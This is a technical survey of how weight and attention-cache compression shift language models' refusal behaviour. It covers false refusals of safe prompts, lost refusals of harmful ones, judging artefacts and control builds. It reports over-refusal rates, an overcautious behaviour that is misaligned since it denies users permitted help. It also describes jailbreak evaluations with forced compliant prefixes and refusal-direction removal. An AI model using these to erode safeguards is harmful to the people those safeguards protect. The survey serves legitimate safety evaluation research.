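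| Only false compliance rises | 55% | 5% | 0.75 | 1.77 | +0.76 | 40 |
| Both errors rise | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0 | 20 |

The balanced score, the average of the two rates of correct decisions, falls to 0.75 for all three models, although one refuses nearly half of safe requests and another complies with nearly half of harmful ones. These two models also have the same d', so only c shows that their thresholds are on opposite sides. The model with both errors has a lower d' than the other two, even though its balanced score is the same.

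The last column counts refusals that turned into compliance, as Xu and colleagues do with their ConditionalFlip metric. By this count, the model that now refuses 45 per cent of safe prompts appears undamaged. The count covers only prompts that the original model refused, so it excludes new false refusals, which are safe prompts that the original answered.

A plot of the operating points makes all three cases easy to tell apart, and with many builds it shows whether their points lie along one curve. Each point needs error bars, because without them a point based on 20 prompts looks as precise as one based on 2,000.

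If a study can publish only a few numbers, the best choice is the two error rates and the number of prompts behind each, because readers can calculate the balanced score, d' and c from them. Readers can't work out from these how many responses flipped between refusal and compliance, so a full report would also give four flip counts, one for each direction on each kind of prompt.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 questions. Flips in each direction nearly cancelled out, as they did in Shewale and colleagues' reward models. One 4-bit build got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, but it gave only six fewer correct answers overall.

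Averaging over models can hide just as much. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. 4-bit quantization raised their average refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts only from 18.6 to 19.1 per cent. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. All four changes were significant.

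For the harmful side, Abbas and colleagues used 520 instructions from AdvBench, an older set of blunt harmful requests. Only SmolLM2-360M changed significantly on both sets, and it became more permissive: it refused fewer safe prompts and also failed to refuse 9.8 points more of the harmful ones. So no model in the study became significantly worse on both errors, which is impossible to see from the averages. (The researchers also collected replies to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts but did not analyse them. Those replies would have allowed a comparison on matched prompts.)

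### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

A badly damaged model may write nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor compliance. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes images as well as text. They asked a language model to judge whether each reply refused the harmful request and whether it made sense.

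| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

At 50 per cent pruning the model complied less often than the original, but only because so many of its replies had become incoherent. With only two labels, Elluru and colleagues would have had to count those replies as either refusals or compliance. Counting them as refusals would have made the refusal rate appear to rise from 39 to 44 per cent, while counting them as compliance would have made the compliance rate appear to rise from 61 to 78 per cent. They report these outcomes only for harmful inputs, so we don't know how often the pruned model refused safe ones.

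Incoherent replies can look like a joint failure. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 safe ones, and compression then turns a fifth of each kind of reply into nonsense. The model now refuses 76 harmful prompts and gives useful answers to 76 safe ones. If we count every harmful prompt without a refusal and every safe prompt without a useful answer as errors, both error rates appear to rise from 5 to 24 per cent. But the model now complies with only 4 harmful prompts and refuses only 4 safe ones, down from 5 each. Among its coherent replies, the refusal rates are still 95 and 5 per cent, so it distinguishes harmful prompts from safe ones as well as it did before.

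Excluding incoherent replies can also make a model look better than it is, if borderline prompts produce more nonsense than easy ones. A paired comparison should at least use the same prompts for both versions. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) does this when it compares two ways of sampling from a language model on safe XSTest prompts. It keeps only the outputs that received a valid label under both methods, which left 593 of 750 for one model.

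Studies should also state how they count replies that the judge fails to label. *Safety for Whom?* counts a reply as a non-refusal if the judge's output lacks the expected wording. This has little effect if such outputs are rare. But if they are more common for a degraded model's replies, the rule will lower the apparent refusal rate on both safe and harmful prompts, which looks like a higher threshold for refusing.

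*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts full and partial refusals of safe prompts separately, then adds them to get its false refusal rate. Readers who consider a partial answer good enough can therefore leave out the partial refusals. Models also sometimes deflect by writing fluently about something other than the request, and researchers should report how they classify these replies.

### Judges that make mistakes

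Instead of reading every reply, researchers usually search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", or use a trained classifier or another language model as a judge. A harm classifier is unsuitable for measuring refusals of safe prompts, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful and the classifier correctly labels it safe. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) scored the same models' replies to safe XSTest prompts with both phrase matching and the harm classifier Llama Guard 3. For one fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, phrase matching found 36.0 per cent refusals, whereas Llama Guard flagged none of the replies. For another version, the figures were 31.6 and 0.8 per cent.

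The opposite mistake is to score replies to harmless requests with a test for harmful answers. *Silent Alarm* (2026) compares models at several levels of quantization and scores their replies to dangerous prompts with a grader from the StrongREJECT benchmark. On safe prompts, the same grader mostly measures helpfulness and often marks a sensible answer as harmful. The study therefore reports only the refusal rate for its 320 safe prompts.

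Phrase matching, which identifies refusals by their wording, can overcount or undercount them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared it with the agreed verdict of two language models on replies to 7,664 benchmark prompts. Phrase matching overestimated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8 per cent against 20.9) because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It underestimated Claude Opus 5's (7.0 per cent against 11.5) because that model phrases its refusals conversationally. *The Tokens Strike Back* reports a much larger gap for one model's replies to unsafe XSTest prompts. Matching the opening words classified 53.5 per cent of them as refusals, while the classifier WildGuard put the figure at 97.5 per cent.

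A before-and-after comparison suffers more when degradation changes how a model words its refusals, because the measurement error is then no longer constant. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect after deleting about 70 per cent of the cache entries of Qwen2.5-3B on long prompts. Phrase matching showed the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests falling from 98.0 to 80.5 per cent, whereas the HarmBench classifier put it at 99.0 per cent before and 99.5 after. A human annotator read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model gave no help but did not use the usual phrases.

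Phrase matching is sometimes right about a decline, though. On 200 official HarmBench prompts, both methods showed a 4.5-point drop, and the classifier's drop was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether either method would have missed new false refusals.

Abbas and colleagues express the general problem as a formula. Let R be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that the judge detects, and f the share of other replies that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is then:

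M = s·R + f·(1 − R)

With the subscripts 1 and 2 for the original and degraded models, the measured change is:

M₂ − M₁ = (s₁ − f₁)(R₂ − R₁) + (s₂ − s₁)R₂ + (f₂ − f₁)(1 − R₂)

The first term is the true change, made smaller by the judge's errors, and it has the right sign if the judge is better than chance. The other two terms are zero if the judge is equally accurate on both versions. If it isn't, they can show a change where there was none or reverse the sign of a real one.

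Judging errors can also make a compressed model appear to comply with more harmful prompts and refuse more safe ones when its decisions haven't changed. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful prompts and 5 per cent of safe ones, both before and after compression. Before compression, the judge detects 95 per cent of refusals and mislabels 2 per cent of other replies as refusals. Compression makes the replies harder to classify, so the judge then detects only 85 per cent of refusals and mislabels 10 per cent of other replies. The measured refusal rate falls from 90 to 81 per cent on harmful prompts and rises from 7 to 14 per cent on safe ones.

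Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 replies, then used the labels to correct the automatic counts and estimate the true change in their eight small models. After they had fixed its worst faults, phrase matching showed refusals of harmful prompts falling by 4.7 points at 4 bits. They estimated that 2.6 of those points were new harmful compliance, 1.0 was replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 was replies that a person would still have called refusals.

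This correction assumes that replies with the same automatic labels are equally likely to be harmful at both precisions, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge is a weak point. They had only 51 human-labelled replies to check this, and their estimate of the difference ranged from −23 to +31 points. An error of just 2.6 points would cancel the rise in harmful compliance. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people label both versions' replies wherever the outcome changed. Potraghloo and colleagues did this for two of their models under one jailbreak, which makes their human estimate more convincing.

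### Refusals that come from a filter

When researchers test a model through a provider's servers, some refusals may come from a separate classifier that stops a request before or during the model's reply. Jordan used the status codes that providers return with each response to separate these blocks from the model's own refusals.

Counting filter blocks as refusals made the largest difference for Claude Opus 5. On OR-Bench's hard subset, which consists of safe prompts, the filter blocked 17.4 per cent of requests and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so the filter accounted for 73.7 per cent of the apparent false refusals. Over all 7,664 prompts, the filter blocked 794 and the model refused 790. Filters blocked far fewer requests to the other models: 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. A ranking that combined filter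 blocks with model refusals would therefore partly reflect differences between the filters.

A filter can also hide degradation. If compression doubled the written refusals of a model like Opus 5 on the hard subset, the combined rate would rise only from 23.6 to about 30 per cent, assuming the filter stayed the same. The filter also stopped 34.6 per cent of the HarmBench prompts in Jordan's test, so no false compliance could appear on those prompts, however badly the model had degraded. Conversely, a compressed copy run on someone's own computer has no filter, so compared with the hosted model it may seem to have lost refusals that the model itself never made.

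### Why a comparison needs a control build

A compressed copy of a model often differs from the original in more than compression. It may also run on different software, in different batches, or with different low-level arithmetic routines. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects separately on the same 2,400 decisions, using two decision models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Restarting the server or changing the batch size, software or arithmetic routine flipped between 0 and 0.92 per cent of decisions. Quantization to 8 bits flipped 0.88 to 2.12 per cent, and quantization to 4 bits flipped 3.50 to 5.79 per cent.

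These figures show why an almost lossless copy is a useful control. In llama.cpp, the 8-bit copies differed from unrounded copies on only 21 and 25 of the 2,400 decisions, while the 4-bit copies differed on 139 and 84. The 8-bit differences were close to the largest ones caused by a restart alone, which were 20 and 22 in a different program. An 8-bit copy goes through the same conversion and runs on the same software as a 4-bit copy, but with much less rounding. If a study of refusals found the same rise in both errors in the two copies, the likely cause would be something they share, such as a wrongly formatted prompt, rather than the loss of precision.

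Subtracting one effect from another can't replace this control, because some flips cancel out. In the smaller model, one kind of 8-bit quantization flipped 51 decisions when the software stayed the same, but only 47 when the software changed too. The amount of noise also depends on the build. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit build three times with identical settings and found differences of 4, 22 and 22 decisions between pairs of runs. They recommend repeating each quantized build more than once and reporting the largest difference.

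Refusals may be noisier than these decisions because they develop over the course of a free-form reply. Jordan took prompts from a benchmark's non-harmful tier that six hosted models had refused and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9 and 15.0 per cent of the prompts received a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan used the providers' default settings, which include random sampling, so greedy decoding should reduce this variation.

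An 8-bit copy may be a poor control. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), a common method that rounds activations as well as weights, and found that its output depends on which prompts share a batch. With SmolLM2-1.7B, reordering the same 520 harmful prompts changed the refusal label on 35 replies, compared with 1 for the 16-bit original. In either order, the 8-bit copy also refused 9 to 10 percentage points more of the prompts than the original did. A researcher who assumed this copy was nearly lossless would have compared the 4-bit build with a control that was already more cautious on harmful prompts than the original. Running one prompt at a time, or at least keeping the batches identical, removes the effect of batch order but not the shift in refusals. The control should therefore also be compared with the original on both safe and harmful prompts.

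## Compressing the attention cache

When software rounds the keys and values in a model's cache, every later attention step reads the same inexact copies. An error in one prompt token's key can therefore change every word of the reply, and each changed word adds its own altered key and value to the cache.

Errors in the keys usually do more damage than errors in the values. Values enter a layer's output through a weighted average, where many small errors partly cancel out. Keys determine the weights, through the exponential in the softmax. For example, if two earlier tokens have attention scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73 and 27 per cent. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, both weights become 50 per cent, and one of those tokens might be the word that makes a request harmful.

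Xu and colleagues tested keys and values separately. At 4 bits, rounding only the keys of Qwen-2.5-7B turned 92.2 per cent of its refusals of harmful requests into compliance, while rounding only the values did this to 0.6 per cent. The gap was much smaller in Mistral-7B, at 11.6 per cent for keys and 8.8 per cent for values.

### How the study measured refusals

The study covers eleven chat models with between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Yi, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The researchers rounded the keys and values to between 8 and 2 bits and converted them back before the attention step, which reproduces the loss of precision without saving any memory. (In a check on Qwen-2.5-7B with real 4-bit storage, all 19 refusals tested turned into compliance.)

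The 1,894 prompts came from five sets:

- 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench
- 320 harmful requests from HarmBench
- 450 prompts from XSTest, of which 250 are safe
- 63 prompts of the researchers' own, covering harmful requests, private information and jailbreaks
- 541 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions

Only XSTest measured false refusal. The models used greedy decoding and wrote up to 256 tokens per reply. The classifier WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 200 replies.

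The main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of the original model's refusals that the compressed model turns into compliance:

ConditionalFlip = (prompts the original refused and the compressed model answered) ÷ (prompts the original refused)

If the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and the compressed model answers 20 of those 80, ConditionalFlip is 25 per cent. The formula leaves out the other 20 prompts, some of which the compressed model may now refuse, so it gives only a range for the new refusal rate. If the original refused a share R of the prompts and a share F of those refusals flipped, the compressed model refuses between R(1 − F) and 1 − RF of the prompts, which is 60 to 80 per cent in this example.

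### Both errors rise in all eleven models at 2 bits

The appendix gives XSTest results for every model. In the table below, the last column is the range calculated from ConditionalFlip.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, original | Safe prompts refused, 2 bits | Unsafe prompts refused, original | Unsafe prompts refused, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.8% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 58.5–67.5% |
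| Mistral-7B | 7.2% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 27.0–41.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.0% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 28.5–49.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 82.4% | 93.0% | 31.5–38.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.0% | 85.2% | 76.5% | 34.5–58.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 85.2% | 95.0% | 50.5–55.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.4% | 48.4% | 98.0% | 17.0–19.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.2% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 24.0–32.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 12.0% | 82.4% | 91.5% | 63.0–71.5% |
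| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 87.0% | 27.0–40.0% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.4% | 92.4% | 83.5% | 43.5–60.0% |

Xu and colleagues single out Yi-1.5-9B as an example. Its false refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 85.2 per cent, and it answered 54.9 per cent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Even if it had started refusing every unsafe prompt it used to answer, it would refuse only 58.0 per cent of all unsafe prompts, down from 76.5. The same calculation also gives a drop for each of the other ten models, so by these labels all eleven show joint failure at 2 bits.

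### Why noise cannot explain the 2-bit results

In every row of the table, the 2-bit model refuses safe prompts more often than unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B's d' fell from 2.8 before compression to between −1.4 and −0.8 afterwards. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have lost the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, and their theory treats rounding as random noise added to each prompt's margin. But a complete loss of that ability would make the two refusal rates equal.

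Noise alone cannot push a refusal rate past 50 per cent, so it could not have raised false refusals from 2 to 85 per cent. Combining noise with a lower threshold for refusal explains little more, because a lower threshold should also have raised refusals of unsafe prompts. Noise also fails to explain the AdvBench results, where nine of the eleven models lost more than 80 per cent of their refusals at 2 bits, because zero-mean noise can flip at most about half of them.

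A likelier explanation is that many of the 2-bit replies don't reflect a decision to refuse or comply, because the models were so badly damaged that they probably wrote a lot of nonsense. The damage shows in their perplexity on encyclopedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B's perplexity rose from 5.3 to 225. Even the least affected model, Mistral-Small-24B, went from 10 to 100, and several others were in the thousands.

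The judge, WildGuard, sometimes counted nonsense as refusal. Rounding only the keys of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3 bits produced more harmful compliance than rounding both the keys and values, which seems backwards. On the 16 prompts responsible for the difference, the replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters when only the keys were rounded. When both were rounded, the replies were garbled and averaged 76 characters, and WildGuard labelled them refusals. The human annotators were also told to label nonsense as refusal. But under the labelling rules in *WildGuard* (2024), a poor attempt at an answer is *not* a refusal, so a half-coherent reply could be labelled either way.

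Refusals of unsafe prompts fell, though, and fell furthest on the most blatant requests. They would have risen if the judge had labelled all nonsense as refusal. At 2 bits, Phi-3.5-mini refused 91.2 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, at most 32 per cent of its unsafe prompts and 1.9 per cent of AdvBench's instructions. The rates for all eleven models follow this order. Either every model came to refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones, or the judge, which reads the prompt along with the reply, tends to label broken text as refusal after a harmless prompt and as compliance after a harmful one. The second explanation seems more likely to me, since the models come from different developers but share one judge.

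 Pairing the same nonsense with safe and unsafe prompts would test this directly.

Neither of the study's checks of the judge reports accuracy on safe prompts separately, so they don't resolve the question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard with human labels on XSTest replies and found 89.5 per cent agreement, but that figure may not hold for models as badly damaged as these.

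### Milder rounding mostly raises one error

At 4 bits, ten of the eleven models had a perplexity within 20 per cent of normal, and their false refusal rates changed by at most 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its false refusal rate rose from 4.8 to 97.2 per cent and it stopped refusing 60.4 per cent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, but its perplexity was also about 6,900 times normal.

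The 3-bit results are more informative because the damage varies a lot between models. The table lists the models from least to most affected, as measured by perplexity.

| Model at 3 bits | Perplexity, compared with original | Safe prompts refused | Refusals of unsafe prompts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.2× | 12.0% → 22.4% | 2.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3× | 2.0% → 2.0% | 23.5% |
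| Mistral-7B | 1.3× | 7.2% → 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5× | 16.4% → 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2.4× | 4.4% → 14.8% | 6.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.6× | 4.0% → 4.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.6× | 3.2% → 7.2% | 6.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.8× | 7.6% → 30.4% | 6.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.9× | 7.2% → 52.4% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 9.1× | 17.2% → 58.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10,700× | 4.8% → 92.8% | 59.9% |

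Only the last three rows show large increases in both errors. Among the models that still predict text fairly well, Mistral-Small-24B mainly refused more safe prompts, while Yi-1.5-9B refused fewer unsafe prompts without refusing more safe ones.

Phi-3.5-mini and DeepSeek-7B give the best support for the idea that models lose the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. At 3 bits, Phi refuses 52 per cent of safe prompts and between 50 and 58 per cent of unsafe ones, about what heavy noise would produce. DeepSeek refuses 58 per cent of safe prompts and between 64.5 and 71.5 per cent of unsafe ones. However, LLaMA-3.1-8B produced its 16 garbled "refusals" at a similar perplexity to Phi's, so garbled output may have inflated these figures too.

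### Refusals lost at near-normal perplexity

In the study's best-known result, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache had a perplexity only 1.03 times normal, but 15.2 per cent of its refusals on AdvBench flipped to compliance. An operator who monitored only perplexity would have missed this. At 8 bits, only 2.7 per cent flipped, so the conversion process itself explains little of the change.

Overall, though, the model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 per cent. It stopped refusing 50 prompts and started refusing 44 others, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixtral-8x7B lost 10.6 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits and gained as many new ones, so its rate stayed at 72.7 per cent. In both models, rounding seems to have flipped borderline decisions in both directions. The net loss was clearer in Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits, whose AdvBench refusal rate fell from 91.9 to 74.6 per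 cent while its perplexity rose by about a quarter.

The precision at which refusals start to fail varies widely between models. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals fail at 6 bits, where the model also passes only 16.8 per cent of the formatting tests, down from 69.5. DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini lose many refusals at 3 bits, and Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B only at 2. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler before the request did not consistently worsen the losses in the two models tested.

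Xu and colleagues describe cache quantization as a production default in widely used serving software, though few operators would choose a 2-bit cache that ruins a model's writing. In one such program, vLLM, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 7.1 per cent of its refusals on 100 AdvBench prompts with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3 per cent with another. The researchers did not report false refusals for this test.

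### How outlier channels can erase a refusal signal

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their channel geometry. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that makes up a key or value. In most models, a few outlier channels have a much wider range of values than the others, and this matters when channels share a rounding grid:

1. The grid has to cover the widest channel, whose range is R.
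2. With b bits, the grid has 2ᵇ − 1 steps, each R/(2ᵇ − 1) wide.
3. A channel with a narrow range covers only a few of these steps, so rounding removes most of the differences within it.
4. If the model relies on narrow channels to decide whether to refuse, it loses that information even though the large numbers remain fairly accurate.

For example, suppose an outlier channel runs from 0 to 30 and a refusal channel from 0 to 1.5. A 4-bit grid shared by both channels has steps of 2. If the refusal channel holds 0.8 for a harmful prompt and 0.3 for a safe one, both round to 0 and the difference disappears. If the refusal channel had its own 4-bit grid, the steps would be 0.1 and the grid would preserve both values.

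The average squared rounding error is about the step size squared, divided by 12, so it grows with the square of the range. Giving each channel its own grid therefore removes this share of the squared error in the refusal channels:

1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) ÷ R²

Here R_c is the range of channel c. In the example, the share is 1 − (1.5/30)², or 99.75 per cent. If the refusal channel ran from 0 to 27, the share would be 19 per cent. The formula describes numerical error rather than refusals, and it is approximate for very narrow channels because it assumes that values are spread evenly within each step.

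To measure the effect on refusals, the researchers find the layer where rounding does the most damage, then calculate what share of its flips disappears when each channel has its own grid. They call this share Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). In the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, separate grids cut the flip rate from 68.8 to 31.2 per cent, a PCR of 54.5 per cent. They use PCR and the number of sensitive layers to define three failure modes.

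| Failure mode | Where the refusal signal is | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier-crushes-safety | Narrow channels that share a grid with outliers | Finer grids |
| Outlier-as-safety | The outlier channels themselves | Keeping the critical layers at 16 bits |
| Multi-layer dilution | Many layers | Protecting several layers as well as using finer grids |

Gemma-2-9B is the clearest example of the first mode, with a PCR of 100 per cent, although that figure comes from only three flips. Yi-1.5-9B illustrates the third, since 33 of its 48 layers each flip more than 10 per cent of its refusals on the researchers' own prompts when rounded alone. No model clearly shows the second mode, which requires a PCR below 30 per cent, because the lowest PCR in the study is 50 per cent.

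One experiment connects the channels to refusal more directly. The researchers extracted a refusal direction from each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how much rounding error lay along it. The error along this direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen, the more fragile model. But Qwen's total rounding error was also 4.5 times as large, and the comparison covers only one layer in each of two models. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou also use the failure modes in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* to address the dispute over whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

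### Recovery on harmful prompts only

Finer rounding and selective protection restored many of the lost refusals. The table shows some of the AdvBench results. KIVI is an existing quantization method that gives each key channel its own grid.

| Model and cache precision | Remedy | Refusals lost without it | Refusals lost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | First two layers kept at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
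| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Separate grid for every 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Separate grid for every 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 2 bits | KIVI | 58.1% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 2 bits | KIVI | 85.3% | 66.4% |

Protecting Qwen's first two layers adds only 7 per cent to the cache's memory, and the 64-channel grids add about 3 per cent. These results support the view that shared grids cause much of the damage, but PCR is less good at predicting how much a remedy will help. DeepSeek-7B has a PCR of 87.5 per cent, yet KIVI prevented only about a fifth of its losses. KIVI never increased the flip rate in any model, so predicting that finer grids will help at all is an easy test.

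The researchers tested the remedies on harmful prompts but not on XSTest's safe prompts. The study therefore shows that false compliance fell, but not whether false refusals also returned to normal. Finer rounding probably reduces both errors because it brings the whole cache closer to the original, but nobody has checked this in these models.

The same gap matters more for another remedy they tried, a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, the prompt cut Mistral-7B's flip rate from 15.2 to 0.6 per cent. Judging by the percentages, it also raised the uncompressed model's refusals from 328 to about 512 of the 520 prompts, so it made the model far more cautious with or without compression. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that such an instruction would increase false refusals too. With a 2-bit cache, the prompt did not reliably protect against false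 compliance, and the flip rate rose by 16 percentage points in LLaMA-3.1-8B and by 6 to 11 points in three other models.

Some methods shrink the cache by deleting entries instead of rounding them, and these can also weaken refusal. *AnchorKV* (2026) changes the deletion rule so that it is more likely to keep entries resembling a stored pattern for harmful requests. This cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 68 to 13 per cent, with a small loss on long-document tasks. Making the preference much stronger raised the success rate to 78 per cent. This evaluation, too, covered only harmful requests and general ability, not false refusals.

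## Quantizing and pruning the weights

With a 2-bit cache, both errors rose in all eleven models that Xu and colleagues tested, but the effect of compressing the weights varies between models. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that both errors rose when they pruned an untampered Qwen2.5-7B, using SparseGPT to zero two of every four neighbouring weights. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.4 to 2.8 per cent, and harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 7.7 to 25.0 per cent. In other models, compression moved the threshold for refusing up or down but left the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones about the same. In at least one, that ability collapsed while false refusals became less common.

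| Pattern | Source | Model and compression | Harmful requests not fulfilled | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors rise | Egashira and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, half the weights pruned | 92.3% → 75.0% | 0.4% → 2.8% | 4.1 → 2.6 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Threshold falls | Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 55.0% → 65.2% | 9.5% → 15.2% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0.59 → 0.32 |
| Threshold rises | Kaya | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit weights | 76.5% → 66.5% | 21.0% → 12.4% | 1.5 → 1.6 | 0.04 → 0.36 |
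| Discrimination lost, fewer false refusals | *What Breaks and What Comes Back* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, a quarter of the layers removed | 97% → 29–51% | 51% → 12–34% | 1.9 → 0.4–0.6 | −0.95 → 0.2–0.9 |

The two rates in each row determine d' and c. Each row compares a model before and after quantizing or pruning, but the rows use different prompts and judges, so they cannot be used to compare one model with another.

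### Two shifts in opposite directions

Audits of quantized chat models disagree about whether quantization makes them refuse more or less. Kaya considered two explanations. One is that a model might respond in the same way to any weight change of the same size as 4-bit rounding, in which case audits would disagree because they tested different models. The other is that the response might depend on the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit builds of the same model could behave differently.

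Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two settings. In the free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt from WildJailbreak and wrote the whole reply itself. In the forced start, it received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then continued from there. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model without its refusal direction. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, so any damage should be easiest to detect once a reply has begun to comply. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the request asked. Kaya registered the main tests in advance, compared the two versions prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, and made 8-bit copies as controls.

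The controls show how unstable individual replies are. The 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B predicted reference text as well as the original did, but only 8 per cent of its forced-start replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6 per cent of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 percentage points, well within chance. Rerunning the original gave identical text every time, so the software did not cause the differences. Many forced-start replies are probably so close to the threshold that even slight rounding moves some of them across it in each direction.

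At 4 bits, the changes no longer cancelled out in two of the models. With a forced start, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that were harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent, as replies to 68 prompts became harmful and replies to 33 became harmless. Kaya labelled a sample of replies without knowing which version had written them, and estimated a rise of 19 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 33. The estimates differ mainly because the study cut replies off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to comply, whereas the automatic judge tended to count it only if it contained the harmful content itself.

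When Llama-3.2-3B chose its own opening words, the original model complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit version with 34.8 per cent. Only the original complied on 54 of the prompts, and only the 4-bit version did on 13. The 8-bit version's rate differed from the original's by 1.3 points. When Kaya began each reply with "Sure, here is", the difference between the 4-bit version and the original disappeared, so on these prompts it depended on Llama choosing how to begin.

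Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either of these tests.

### Llama's threshold fell

A build that complies with fewer jailbreaks could be mistaken for a safer one. To check, Kaya also gave the models WildJailbreak's 210 harmless requests in jailbreak style. Llama's refusals of these rose from 9.5 to 15.2 per cent. If we treat every unfulfilled jailbreak as a refusal, we can calculate discrimination before and after quantization:

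Before: d' = z(55.0%) − z(9.5%) = 0.13 + 1.31 = 1.44

After: d' = z(65.2%) − z(15.2%) = 0.39 + 1.03 = 1.42

Discrimination hardly changed, while the criterion c fell from 0.59 to 0.32, so the 4-bit build is more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. Noise could not have produced this result, because the refusal rate on harmful prompts moved away from 50 per cent.

The calculation is approximate because unfulfilled jailbreaks include incoherent replies as well as refusals, and because a partial answer counts as fulfilling a harmful request but as refusing a harmless one. The comparison on harmless prompts was also exploratory. Kaya had not registered it and did not correct its p-value of 0.017 for the study's other comparisons. Based on the study's intervals for the two shifts, d' could have changed by as much as about 0.25 in either direction.

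The threshold also did not move equally for all requests. On XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts, Llama's false refusal rate was 17.2 per cent before quantization and 16.8 per cent after. Perhaps the 4-bit build had become more likely to refuse requests written in a jailbreak style, whatever their content. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the build also complied 5.0 points less often on SORRY-Bench, whose harmful requests include plainly phrased ones.

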